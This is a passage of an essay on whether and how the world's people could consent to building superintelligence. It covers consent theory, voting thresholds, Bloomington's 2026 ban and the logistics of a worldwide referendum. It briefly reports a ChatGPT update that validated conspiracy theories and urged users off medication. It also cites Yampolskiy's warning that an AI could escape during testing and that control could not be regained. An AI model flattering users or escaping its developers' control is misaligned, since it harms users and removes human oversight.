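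He would instead introduce technologies gradually, watch their effects and judge the experiment by the broader principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. This is sensible for technologies whose early failures are small enough to learn from, but it helps much less if the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again.

Geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, comes closer to superintelligence because its effects could reach everyone. The Oxford Principles, guidelines for governing it, recommend that researchers notify and consult the people affected and ideally obtain their prior informed consent. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* lists the obstacles. Researchers cannot ask everyone, least of all people who have not been born. They cannot remove deep scientific uncertainty by explaining it,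 and some schemes leave no way to opt out. All these obstacles apply to the ballot question too. Wong also warns that demanding everyone's explicit consent assumes a political ideal that people can reasonably dispute.

In *Earned Consent*, written amid a worsening climate crisis, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that other considerations can override the need for consent to solar geoengineering. Someone applying this argument to AI would have to show that a comparable disaster is coming and that superintelligence is needed to prevent it, since ordinary hopes for economic growth would not be enough.

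The mathematician Olle Häggström puts the case for asking permission more simply in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a family in a taxi when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver did ask first. Häggström complains that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking.

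Even so, Häggström does not think each of them should have a veto. He draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who pointed out that a universal veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, while anything weaker leaves individuals unable to opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent fits large engineering projects badly, but that AI companies still need democratic consent from the whole population. He would seek it through elections with AI risk central to the campaign and a well-informed electorate. He says neither existed in August 2025.

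### Consent to an outcome, a risk or a procedure

People disagree partly because they confuse different things that someone might consent to. A patient who agrees to have a foot amputated consents to an outcome, but voters cannot consent to the outcome of building superintelligence because nobody knows what that outcome would be.

The taxi passengers are deciding whether to accept a risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that people name the largest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. He calls this a "Faust parameter", and his own is 2%. He defends this figure by arguing that other dangers also threaten humanity and that AI might help avert them. Häggström argues that even a small risk can be alarming, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 8,000 deaths. He also notes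 that decision theorists disagree about how far to trust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

Repeated releases make this worse. If each new system carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Voters would therefore need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each system. Either limit would mean little unless the inspectors could estimate the risk. The taxi passengers know that their risk is 1%, but no one has a reliable figure for superintelligence.

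People can also consent to a procedure. In medical research, "broad consent" means agreeing to the way an institution governs its studies, without approving each study. The invented ballot question is mostly a request for this kind of permission. Voters would need to know less about neural networks and more about the inspectors' independence, powers and record, which people without technical training can judge more easily. Wong notes that it is controversial whether broad consent is genuine consent. At the least, people who consent to a procedure with no upper limit on the risk it can approve are agreeing to any level of risk.

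The order of review and consent also matters. *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (Yampolskiy, 2013) proposed expert boards, modelled on those that review medical research, to decide whether an AI project might lead to a system with general intelligence. A medical board normally examines a study before volunteers decide whether to join, but on the invented ballot the public votes yes before inspectors decide which machine the vote applies to.

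### The evidence from unread terms

Internet companies ask huge numbers of people for consent, and researchers have measured how much attention people pay to these requests. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Participants could accept the privacy policy without opening it, but had to go through a page of terms of service. Under those terms, NameDrop would share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and would take their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed these clauses.

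Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the experiment with older people and changed the payment to a kidney or other "redundant organ".

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 543 undergraduates | 500 US adults aged 50 and over |
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
| Time needed to read the terms | 15–17 minutes | 16–27 minutes |
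| Average time spent on the terms | 51 seconds | 81.4 seconds |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |

A few slow readers pulled the undergraduates' average up to 51 seconds, while the median was 14 seconds. Those who declined the terms spent about 90 seconds longer on them. People also seem to overstate how much they read, since 65% of Americans over 50 had said in a survey that they read privacy policies.

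These experiments show that a recorded "I agree" is very weak evidence that someone knows what they have agreed to, but they do not predict how people would vote on AI. The participants thought they were evaluating a website before its launch, and the older group's invitation mentioned that their accounts could be deleted afterwards, whereas a worldwide referendum would come with campaigns, news coverage and arguments at home.

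Presentation makes some difference to whether people read what they are agreeing to. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a study in which almost 80% of participants ticked a box without opening the linked policy. People who had a 451-word version placed in front of them looked at it for nearly a minute. A short explanation printed on the ballot paper would probably reach more voters than a long one on a website, but it would have to leave out most of what specialists disagree about. Medical consent forms have the same problem, since a form that lists every serious risk can become too long to understand.

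### The cost of informing everyone

Giving all eight billion people on Earth a ten-hour briefing would take 80 billion hours of their time, equal to a year of full-time work by 40 million people at 2,000 hours each. If an hour of a person's time is worth $5 on average, the total is $400 billion, or $50 per person. Teaching people in groups of 20 would also take 4 billion hours of teachers' time, or a year of full-time work by two million teachers. Restricting the briefing to adults would reduce all these totals by perhaps a third.

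Ten hours of teaching is a modest demand on each person, at less than 12 minutes a week for a year. Finding two million teachers whom every government trusts would be harder. AI tutors would be cheaper, but the companies asking for permission would have built them. A consent assembly of 1,000 people would need only 10,000 hours of its members' time. Most voters in ordinary referendums manage with shortcuts such as endorsements. Whichever method the organisers chose, ten hours of teaching could at best give the public the knowledge specialists have, and specialists do not know whether superintelligence could be controlled.

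### Does using AI count as consent?

If a billion people use ChatGPT every month, one might conclude from their behaviour that they have already accepted the development of AI. Wong calls this model implied consent, in which someone infers permission from what people do or fail to do.

Implied consent is sometimes valid. When a nurse approaches with a syringe and the patient does not object, the patient has consented, because both understand what silence means there. No such convention makes asking a chatbot for a recipe count as permission for a company to build superintelligence. At most, the user has accepted the terms of that product, probably without reading them. Many users work for employers who chose the software, so their use may reflect their employer's preferences more than their own. People who have never used AI have not signaled agreement at all, but would face the same risk.

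People's use of AI is also poor evidence of what they would say if asked. A person can enjoy today's chatbots and oppose superintelligence. Yampolskiy, for example, recommends narrow AI tools and calls for a ban on general superintelligence. Most of the Americans in Bryson Gillette's poll also wanted superhuman AI restricted or never built. Usage figures can show that people find a product worth having at its current price and risk, but not that they accept the next system.

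### Permission that people can take back

Voters would learn much more about a powerful AI system after its release, so one response to their ignorance is to make permission revocable. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) endorse the principle that real consent to data collection must be open to adjustment and withdrawal. If permission for an AI system were revocable, voters would not have to be right the first time, and people who were too young to vote, or not yet born, would have a chance to change the decision later.

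Companies can withdraw ordinary AI systems quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that the company noticed because the failure was widespread and easy to share online. They propose permanent systems that collect people's reports of harm and look for patterns, as the United States does for vaccine side effects. The public could use such reports to decide when to reconsider its permission. But in 2025 users could only complain, and OpenAI decided whether to reverse the update.

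A right to revoke consent needs somebody with the power to enforce it. A ballot could state that permission expires after two years unless another vote renews it. Opponents would then not have to organise a second worldwide referendum against companies already making money from the technology, although the cost of informing everyone would recur every two years.

Even if permission has an expiry date, that date may come too late. Van de Poel describes a dilemma formulated by David Collingridge, in which people do not know a technology's effects while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they know them, it is often too entrenched to remove. A hospital that has dismissed half its radiologists cannot switch off its diagnostic system overnight. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it after a vote withdraws permission.

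People might be unable to withdraw their consent to superintelligence at all. Yampolskiy warned in 2013 that if humanity handed its future to machines, "it will not be able to take the power back". Consent to something irreversible can still be valid, as it is for many surgical operations, but patients can change their minds until the anaesthetic takes effect. On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy argued that an AI system could already be capable of escaping while its developers were still testing it. If he is right, people can safely refuse only before anyone trains the system, when the inspectors on the invented ballot would have only plans and weaker systems to examine.

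## Who would have to agree, and how many of them?

If people can safely refuse superintelligence only before anyone trains it, their votes have to be counted before then, and they won't all agree. People can waive only their own rights. A homeowner can let a builder knock down her own wall, but if she shares it with a neighbour, she needs the neighbour's agreement too. Suppose six billion people voted yes on the invented ballot question and two billion voted no. The six billion would have accepted the risk for themselves, but the other two billion would still have a complaint against anyone who exposed them to it, unless there is a further reason to treat the majority's answer as theirs.

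### Locke's answer and Simmons's doubts

John Locke argued in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody comes under political power without their own consent. But he held that people who agree to form a community also agree to follow its majority, because a single body can move only one way and has to go where the greater force carries it. Each member must therefore consent to join, but later decisions need only a majority, unless the members agreed on a larger number. Locke thought a community that required unanimity for everything would soon break up, since illness and business keep some people away and the rest disagree.

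On Locke's theory, a national referendum is much easier to defend than a worldwide one, because humanity has never formed a single political community. States have joined the United Nations, but its charter does not let a majority of the world's people decide anything. A worldwide referendum would therefore have to found the community and use its authority at the same time.

Locke also had to explain how people who never signed anything had joined their own states. He said that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that this is like saying a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume's objection is stronger for a worldwide decision, because people can't avoid it by moving to another country.

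The philosopher A. John Simmons takes consent as seriously as Locke did, but concludes that few people have given it. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he argued that silence counts as consent only if people know their consent is at issue, have a reasonable time and an easy way to object, and would not suffer serious harm for objecting. Hardly anyone's relationship with their government meets these conditions. A worldwide ballot would do better, because it openly invites objections by a certain date. But a no vote would not exempt the voter from the result, so voting no would be more like asking everyone to refuse than refusing for oneself.

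Simmons also warned that voting often expresses only a preference. A prisoner who votes on the evening meal has not agreed to be in prison. Similarly, someone could vote no on superintelligence to protect herself while denying that the world had any right to hold the vote.

### Group consent by Indigenous peoples

Group consent exists in international practice. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to seek the "free, prior and informed consent" of Indigenous peoples before approving projects that affect their lands. Each people decides through its own representative institutions, so the threshold varies with its customs. A 1997 Philippine law defines this consent as the consensus of all members, reached according to customary law.

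One of the clearest refusals came from the Niyamgiri hills in eastern India, where the company Vedanta wanted to mine bauxite. In 2013 India's Supreme Court let village assemblies decide whether the mine would violate their religious and community rights. All 12 villages that voted rejected the mine, and the national government then refused permission. The court relied on Indian forest law rather than the UN declaration, but the procedure was much the same. The state government had picked the 12 from many more villages around the hills, and campaigners objected to the selection.

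Elsewhere, governments often treat the requirement as a duty to consult, and they dispute whether it gives communities a veto. The requirement also works best under conditions that a worldwide vote would lack. The villages already had assemblies and a shared claim to the land, and the request came from an outside company. In a worldwide vote on superintelligence, the people who want to build it would belong to the same electorate as those who might refuse.

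Indigenous peoples number about 476 million, or 6% of humanity. A simple majority of the world could easily outvote them, but if a proposal needed 95% agreement, they could block it by themselves if they all refused.

### The arithmetic of thresholds

A supermajority is a required share of votes larger than one half. If all eight billion people voted, the threshold would determine how many of them the winners could overrule.

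| Share that must agree | Largest number overruled |
|---|---|
| More than half | Just under 4 billion |
| Two-thirds | About 2.7 billion |
| 95% | 400 million |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| Everyone | 0 |

In a world of eight billion people, even a 95% rule could overrule 400 million, which is more than the population of the United States. Unanimity would overrule nobody, but it is unachievable, because even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusers.

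Unanimity is possible in small groups. If each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the chance that *n* people all agree is 0.999999 to the power *n*. This is about 92% for a town of 80,000, falls to 50% at roughly 693,000 people, and is effectively zero for the whole world.

Very high thresholds also leave little room for mistaken or insincere votes. In 2013 the American firm Public Policy Polling asked voters whether lizard people control society, and 4% said yes. Some of them were presumably joking or had misheard. If 4% of voters in a worldwide referendum voted no for reasons like these, a proposal that needed 95% approval would fail if just over 1% more voted no because of serious objections.

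The result also depends on whom the organisers count. If 60% of the electorate votes and 95% of them vote yes, only 57% of the electorate has agreed. Organisers can set a quorum, a minimum turnout for the vote to count, as Facebook did when it let its users vote on its policies. They could instead require yes votes from a set share of the whole electorate, so that not voting has the same effect as voting no.

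### The cost of a larger majority

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained how to choose between these thresholds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which side she will be on in future votes. As the required majority grows, she can expect less harm from decisions made against her will, and none at unanimity, because she can then block anything. But reaching agreement also takes more time and bargaining, and this effort rises steeply near unanimity, because each remaining hold-out can demand something in return for a vote. The best rule minimizes the harm and effort combined, and it is not necessarily a simple majority.

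Buchanan and Tullock drew these costs as curves, which can be illustrated with an invented formula. Let *q* be the required share, *A*(1 − *q*) the expected harm from being outvoted, where *A* measures how much is at stake, and *q*/(1 − *q*) the cost of reaching agreement. The total is smallest when 1 − *q* = 1/√*A*, so the best threshold is 50% when *A* is 4 and 95% when *A* is 400.

| Required share | Total cost if *A* = 4 | Total cost if *A* = 400 |
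|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 201 |
| Two-thirds | 3.3 | 135 |
| 95% | 19.2 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 103 |

Multiplying the stakes by 100 moves the best voting threshold from half to 95%. That seems to support requiring a near-unanimous vote on superintelligence, since the harm from losing the vote could include everyone's death.

But the calculation counts wasted time as the only harm from failing to agree, and inaction can do harm too. The political scientist Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that simple majority rule suits a person best if she is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, and minds equally whether a proposal she opposes passes or one she supports fails. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. A supermajority rule also treats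 voters alike, but it favours the option that takes effect if the vote fails.

### Which option is the default?

Suppose 60% of voters want to forbid superintelligence, 40% want to allow it under inspection, and any proposal needs two-thirds of the vote to pass. A proposal to allow it would fail, and nobody could build it. With the same voters, a proposal to forbid it would also fail, and anyone could build it. No worldwide law forbids superintelligence today, so people who wanted a ban would need a two-thirds vote to get one, unless the organisers agreed to start from a prohibition.

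The ordinary rules of consent support making prohibition the default, since a patient who says nothing has not agreed to surgery. People can also reverse a refusal at the next vote, but they may not be able to reverse a permission.

However, people could also die because of a delay. About 60 million people die each year, and if superintelligence could prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 600,000 deaths that no later vote could reverse. That is a serious loss, but it is much smaller than losing everyone, so the case for a default of no is strong if there is a real chance of losing control.

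### Bloomington's superintelligence ban

The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, tried to make "no" the default in local law. In June 2026 it voted 9–0 for a resolution, City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which called for a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence until the technology was guaranteed to align with human values and well-being. On 4 November the council passed an ordinance against distributing or deploying superintelligence within the city. According to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the ban was meant to be temporary while state and federal law was lacking, and local leaders hoped other cities would follow.

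The reported conditions for lifting the ban were far stricter than those for passing it. Sputnik's *美国布卢明顿市政府禁止使用人工智能* (2026), an article from the Chinese-language service of a Russian state news agency, gave the conditions as a scientific consensus that AI was 99.9999% safe and the consent of 95% of residents. The article is weak evidence for what the final text required. It described the ordinance as a ban on AI in any form, and misreported the size of the council and the effect of leaving the ordinance unsigned. The council had also amended the text before its final vote.

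If the report is right, seven councillors could impose a ban, and lifting it would require the agreement of about 76,000 of the city's roughly 80,000 residents. An ordinary election could not meet this threshold, because it is 95% of residents rather than 95% of votes cast, so children and people who didn't vote would count against repeal. The rule might also have had little legal force. American legislatures generally cannot bind their successors, so a later council could probably have repealed the whole ordinance, including the 95% rule, by an ordinary vote.

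The ordinance first met a different obstacle when Mayor Kerry Thomson announced on 19 November that she would not sign it. She said in a statement, reproduced in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), that the ordinance left open how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to regulate them. She was especially troubled that enforcement might require monitoring private digital activity, and worried about discouraging local researchers and investors. The ordinance's sponsor, councillor Dave Rollo, had told the council the day before that the ban did not cover the AI that local businesses and Indiana University were using.

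The mayor stopped the ordinance by refusing to sign it. In Indiana, an ordinance counts as vetoed if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days. Sputnik reported the opposite rule, under which the ordinance would have become law automatically.

The council could override the veto with six of its nine votes. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that seven members voted for the ordinance on 4 November and the other two were absent, so an override could still pass if one supporter voted against it. An override had to come at the council's first meeting after the mayor's deadline, according to *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure*, a B Square Bulletin article about an earlier dispute. That meeting was due on 2 December. It is unclear whether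 the council attempted an override. Rollo told Askins that he hoped to work with the mayor on a version she would sign.

### Whose votes count?

A threshold is meaningless until somebody decides whose votes count. Voters cannot settle this themselves, because someone would first have to decide who could vote on it.

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. For example, the life of a farmer in Bolivia may change completely if the world permits superintelligence, but not if the world refuses it. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. He accepted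 that this would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything, or else require countries to compensate the outsiders they harm. Giving everyone a vote seems excessive for most decisions, such as where to put a bus stop, but it clearly makes sense for superintelligence, because a loss of control could kill anyone.

The rival all-subjected principle gives a vote to the people whom a law would bind. It easily justifies national elections, but it would give the Bolivian farmer no say over an American law that let American companies build superintelligence. She would get a vote only if the decision were a rule binding everyone, such as a worldwide treaty. The principle can still extend votes across borders. Sputnik reported that people outside Bloomington could break its ordinance by causing an AI agent to act on a local network, so under this principle they would have a claim to vote there.

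Some philosophers, including Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that people with more at stake should get more votes. Under this view, people would still have roughly equal votes on questions of survival, because everyone has a life to lose. Their votes on how to share the profits from AI would be unequal, and they would disagree about who had the larger stake.

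Sceptics object that the world's people are too divided to form an electorate, since they have no common language, media or political life. In *Can There Be a Global Demos?* (2010), Christian List and Mathias Koenig-Archibugi replied that a people needs the capacity to act as a group democratically, not a shared culture. This capacity includes holding reasonably consistent positions. An electorate would lack that consistency if it voted to permit superintelligence and also to close every laboratory that could build it. They thought that a population could develop this capacity through democratic institutions, and that it might do so for some issues before others. So a world that could not agree on taxes or religion could still form an electorate on AI. But their argument shows only that a global electorate is possible, and a single ballot would do little to build the institutions it needs.

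### Counting people or counting states

If each person has one vote, seven countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) contain about half the electorate. The UN General Assembly instead gives each state one vote, so Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people count for as much as India's 1.4 billion. Two-thirds of the Assembly's members could outvote the rest while representing only about 8% of the world's population. Giving each person one vote also assumes that organisers can tell how many separate people are voting, which might be harder if voters' brains were linked.

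Federations often require a majority of member states as well as a majority of voters. Switzerland applies this rule to constitutional amendments. In 2020 an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for abuses abroad won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. Australia has a similar rule for its states, and voters there have approved only eight of 45 proposed amendments.

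A worldwide double majority, of both people and states, would stop either a few populous countries or many tiny ones from deciding for everyone. But it would favour the default, as a supermajority does, because each extra requirement is another way for a proposal to fail. It also would not protect any particular country from being outvoted. A ban could pass even if the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, both voted against it.

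### Children and people not yet born

About 2.4 billion people are under 18, so if only adults could vote, even a unanimous yes would come from just 70% of humanity. Organisers could lower the voting age to 16, as Austria and Brazil have done for national elections, but this would still leave out most children. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents cast votes for their children. This would give families more weight, but it would also let parents risk their children's lives. A parent who wanted quick medical progress for herself might not be the best judge of her child's interest in the next 80 years.

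Future people cannot vote, and the decision may affect which of them exist. Some governments have appointed officials to speak for them. Wales, for example, has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies' work and make recommendations but cannot veto decisions. Before a worldwide vote, a similar official could argue that future people have a strong interest in keeping decisions reversible. But nobody could claim that future people had consented, so if building superintelligence requires their consent, no level of support among living people would be enough.

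### Consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues propose obtaining a population's consent through a consent assembly instead of asking each member. The assembly's members discuss a request and then grant consent, refuse it or attach conditions. They developed the idea for personal data, where they see three problems with asking individuals. Organisations often cannot reach everyone concerned, such as passers-by caught on camera. One person's data can reveal things about other people, so the harm is shared. And properly informing every user has proved impractical. All three problems are worse with superintelligence.

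Their paper is a work of speculative design, a method for exploring an alternative future by describing it in detail. It describes two imagined assemblies, one that replaces the consent notices on websites and one that decides whether developers may train generative AI on people's data. Kyi and colleagues then work backwards from this future to the changes it would require. They have not run a trial and leave experiments to later research.

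The design has four main parts:

- **Selection.** Organisers choose members at random and balance the group by characteristics such as gender, race, education, income and region, so that it resembles the people affected.
- **Evidence.** Members hear from several parties with different interests in the request, so the company seeking permission is not their only source.
- **Conditions.** Members can say what would have to change before they agreed, which a yes-or-no notice does not allow.
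- **Scope.** The decision covers the wider population that the data processing affects. It can also deal with cases that website notices miss, such as the reuse of data that a company has already collected.

The power to set conditions would be the biggest improvement for the invented ballot question. Members could permit superintelligence on the condition that inspectors applied a stated limit on risk and armies were also subject to inspection, or they could refuse until the inspectorate existed. Voters at a polling station can do this only if someone has already written the conditions into the question.

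Some of the evidence that people could agree is encouraging, but it comes from a different kind of decision. Kyi and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which participants negotiated privacy preferences and reached agreement in 97.5% of scenarios, taking just over three minutes. People can usually tolerate a privacy setting they dislike, so the experiment is weak evidence of what they would do if some of them thought the decision might kill them.

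An assembly also makes a very high threshold unreliable. If exactly 5% of the world would refuse after a full briefing, a random assembly of 100 people would include five refusers on average, but could easily include two or eight by chance. Whether a proposal passed under a 95% rule would therefore depend largely on luck. An assembly of 1,000 would usually include between 36 and 64 refusers, but probably nobody from a group that made up one in a million people.

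The objection from individual rights also applies to assemblies. A thousand people who resemble the world's population can show what the world might accept if it had time to learn, but resembling other people does not give them the right to waive those people's rights. The organisers could follow Locke and first hold a referendum on whether to let an assembly decide. But Buchanan and Tullock thought that everyone should ideally agree on the decision rule, and in a referendum of eight billion people some would refuse, so the assembly would still be deciding for people who had never agreed to let it.

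## How could the choices of billions of people be collected?

A worldwide referendum would have to put the question to about 5.6 billion adults, stop anyone from answering twice, and count the answers in a way the losing side could believe. The organisers could use polling stations or an online ballot, and with either they could let voters pass their votes to someone they trust. They could also have AI systems interview people and summarise the answers, or have AI models predict each person's answer without asking them.

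| Method | Reach | Secrecy | Cost | Resistance to fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polling stations | Nearly every adult, if governments cooperate | Strong, thanks to the booth | A few dollars per voter | Strong, unless the government itself cheats |
| Online ballot | People with internet access | Weak if someone is watching the voter | Low, once every voter has a secure identity | One flaw could change millions of votes |
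| AI-mediated consultation | Mostly people who already use AI | The operator can usually read the answers | Low per interview | Bots can take part, and errors in a summary are hard to spot |
| Digital stand-ins | People who have left enough data | None, since the prediction reveals the answer | Very low | Whoever runs the model controls the answers |

### Scaling up India's election

The largest vote so far was India's 2024 general election. According to the Election Commission of India's *Atlas 2024* (2025), 979.8 million people could vote and 646.4 million did, a turnout of 66%. There were 1,052,664 polling stations, about one for every 930 eligible voters, and the stations extended as high as 15,256 feet in the Himalayas. Voting ran in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June, largely so that security forces could move between regions. The operation involved 15 million polling and security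 staff, nearly 400,000 vehicles and 135 special trains, according to The Pioneer's *India created world record with 64.2 cr people voting in LS polls* (2024).

A world electorate would be 5.7 times as large as India's. At India's ratios, it would need 6 million polling stations and 86 million staff, and a 66% turnout would produce 3.7 billion votes. The vote need not take longer than India's, because each country could use its own schools and officials at the same time. If countries voted on different days, early results could influence later voters. India avoids this by keeping its voting machines sealed and banning exit polls until the last phase is over.

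The cost would be modest. *Getting to the CORE*, a 2006 survey published by the UN Development Programme and the election organisation IFES, estimated that ordinary elections in stable democracies cost roughly $1 to $3 per registered voter. Cambodia's 1993 election, which UN peacekeepers ran, cost about $45 per voter. At $3 per voter, a worldwide vote would cost $17 billion. Even if prices have doubled since the survey, the vote would cost less than a tenth of the $400 billion needed to brief everyone for ten hours.

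Polling stations also make large-scale fraud difficult. Deccan Herald reported 9,634 cases in which Indian voters apparently found that an impostor had already voted in their name, or one for every 67,000 votes. The true number is probably higher, since people who didn't try to vote would not have noticed. But stealing millions of votes this way would require accomplices at thousands of polling stations, and some of them would reveal the fraud.

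This protection fails when the government itself cheats. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes countries with about two-fifths of the world's people as "not free". Some hold no national elections, and others announce whatever result they like. Suppose a government with 1.1 billion adult citizens, about as many as China has, reported that all of them had voted yes. If two-thirds of adults elsewhere voted, "no" would need more than 68% of their votes to win. The organisers could exclude any country that refused observers, but its citizens would face the same risk from superintelligence as everyone else. Publishing each country's count separately would at least show whether the result depended on figures nobody could check.

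### Translating the question

In the invented ballot question, inspectors must judge a system "controllable", which a French translator might well render as *contrôlable*. But *contrôler* usually means "to check", so some French voters would think the inspectors only had to judge that the system could be inspected.

This kind of mistranslation can undermine consent for generations. In 1840 more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown, and nearly all of them signed a Māori version. The English text gave the Crown "sovereignty", while the Māori text gave it *kāwanatanga*, or governance, and promised the chiefs they would keep their own authority. New Zealanders still argue about what the chiefs agreed to.

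Survey researchers often test a translation by having a second translator turn it back into the original language. That might not catch a problem with *contrôlable*, because the second translator could easily render it as "controllable". It would be safer to ask a few hundred speakers of each language to explain the question in their own words before the vote.

### Can an online vote be both secret and verifiable?

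In November 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimated that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. An online-only vote would exclude mainly the poor, since 93% of people are online in high-income countries but only 32% in low-income countries. The share online is also higher in cities (82%) than in rural areas (63%), and higher among men (79%) than women (74%). Voting by text message would not solve the problem, because only 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. Someone who borrows a relative's phone to vote may have to let the relative see the vote.

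Online voters face a different difficulty. At a polling station, the booth hides each voter's choice, and observers can watch the ballot box. An online voter cannot see inside the server, so she wants proof that it counted her vote correctly. But if she can check how her vote was recorded, she can usually show the same proof to a vote buyer, an employer or a violent husband.

In a simplified scheme, a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Each voter splits her vote into two random numbers that add up to it and sends one to each of two rival counting offices.

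| Voter | Vote | Sent to office A | Sent to office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| Second | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Total | 2 | 9 | −7 |

Office A's total is 9 and office B's is −7. Together they make 2, the correct number of yes votes, though neither office knows how anyone voted. To let voters check the count, each office publishes a code for every number it received, and only someone who knows the number can match it to its code. The first voter matches 7 and −6, and knows that her yes is in the total. But if a vote buyer makes her hand over the two numbers, he can check too. (Real systems use far larger numbers, and require a proof that each pair adds up to 0 or 1, so that nobody can slip in a thousand votes at once.)

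Estonia, where just over half of voters voted online in the 2023 parliamentary election, lets people vote online more than once and counts only the last vote. Someone who voted under pressure can vote again later, or cast a paper ballot that replaces her online vote. In 2005 the cryptographers Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed letting each voter produce fake login details to use under pressure. The system appears to accept a vote cast with them but discards it. Both remedies require the voter to have some time alone with a device she can trust. Malicious software on her phone could change the vote before encrypting it, and one piece of software can infect millions of phones. In 2018 the US National Academies advised against returning completed ballots over the internet for reasons like these. Votes also have to stay secret for decades, since a government that broke the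 encryption in 20 years could still punish people for how they voted.

### Proof of personhood

No worldwide electoral roll exists, so an online vote would also need proof of personhood, a way of showing that an account belongs to a unique living human. The best-known system comes from World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes how a device the size of a football, called an Orb, photographs a person's irises and stores an encrypted record that the company cannot read. When the person later needs to prove their identity, an app uses the phone's camera to check them against that record. In October 2026 World announced that the video-calling service Zoom and several financial firms were adopting the system.

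To stop people registering twice, the system has to compare each new iris with every iris already registered. For 5.6 billion adults, that means nearly 16 billion billion comparisons. Even if only one comparison in a trillion matched two different people, the system would make almost 16 million false matches, and each could wrongly bar somebody from voting. The organisers would need offices where these people could appeal.

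World is very far from this scale. It reported scanning more than 18 million people in 160 countries by April 2026, according to CW Pakistan's *Sam Altman's World ID Expands Iris Scan Verification To Major Platforms* (2026). That is about one adult in 310. Fortune (2025) had put the number at 13 million in June 2025, and at that rate, registering every adult would take more than 900 years. The company's larger totals can mislead because they include people who have not been scanned. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* found that only 12.35 million of 26.1 million World ID holders had verified themselves at an Orb in April 2025. Anyone in more than 150 countries can now download the app, but they still have to visit an Orb to prove that they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

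Regulators have objected to World's collection of iris data. By June 2025, Germany and Argentina had investigated the company, and Spain and Hong Kong had banned its scans. World replies that it stores no biometric data itself and that outsiders can audit its code. Good cryptography would answer part of the privacy objection, but people can't replace their irises the way they can replace a stolen password. Cryptography also couldn't stop a verified person from selling access to their account. In a referendum on superintelligence, a company co-founded by the head of OpenAI would decide who counted as a voter.

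India has shown that a government can do this on a far larger scale. Its Aadhaar identity system has registered well over a billion people by fingerprint and iris, but it uses a central database, which World says it avoids. Many voters would not want every government to have such a database.

### Passing a vote to someone else

Delegated voting, also called liquid democracy, lets people vote directly or give their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on. Anyone can take their vote back at any time.

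Suppose seven people vote on the ballot question. Asha, Ben and Chloe know little about AI and delegate to their friend Dev. Dev delegates to Emma, an engineer, who now has five votes and casts them all for yes. Farid and Grace vote no, so yes wins by 5 to 2. Then Asha learns how Emma voted, takes her vote back and votes no, which narrows the yes lead to 4 to 3. If Dev does the same, he takes Ben's and Chloe's votes with him, and no wins by 6 to 1. Ben's and Chloe's votes have changed from yes to no without either of them doing anything, and they may not know it.

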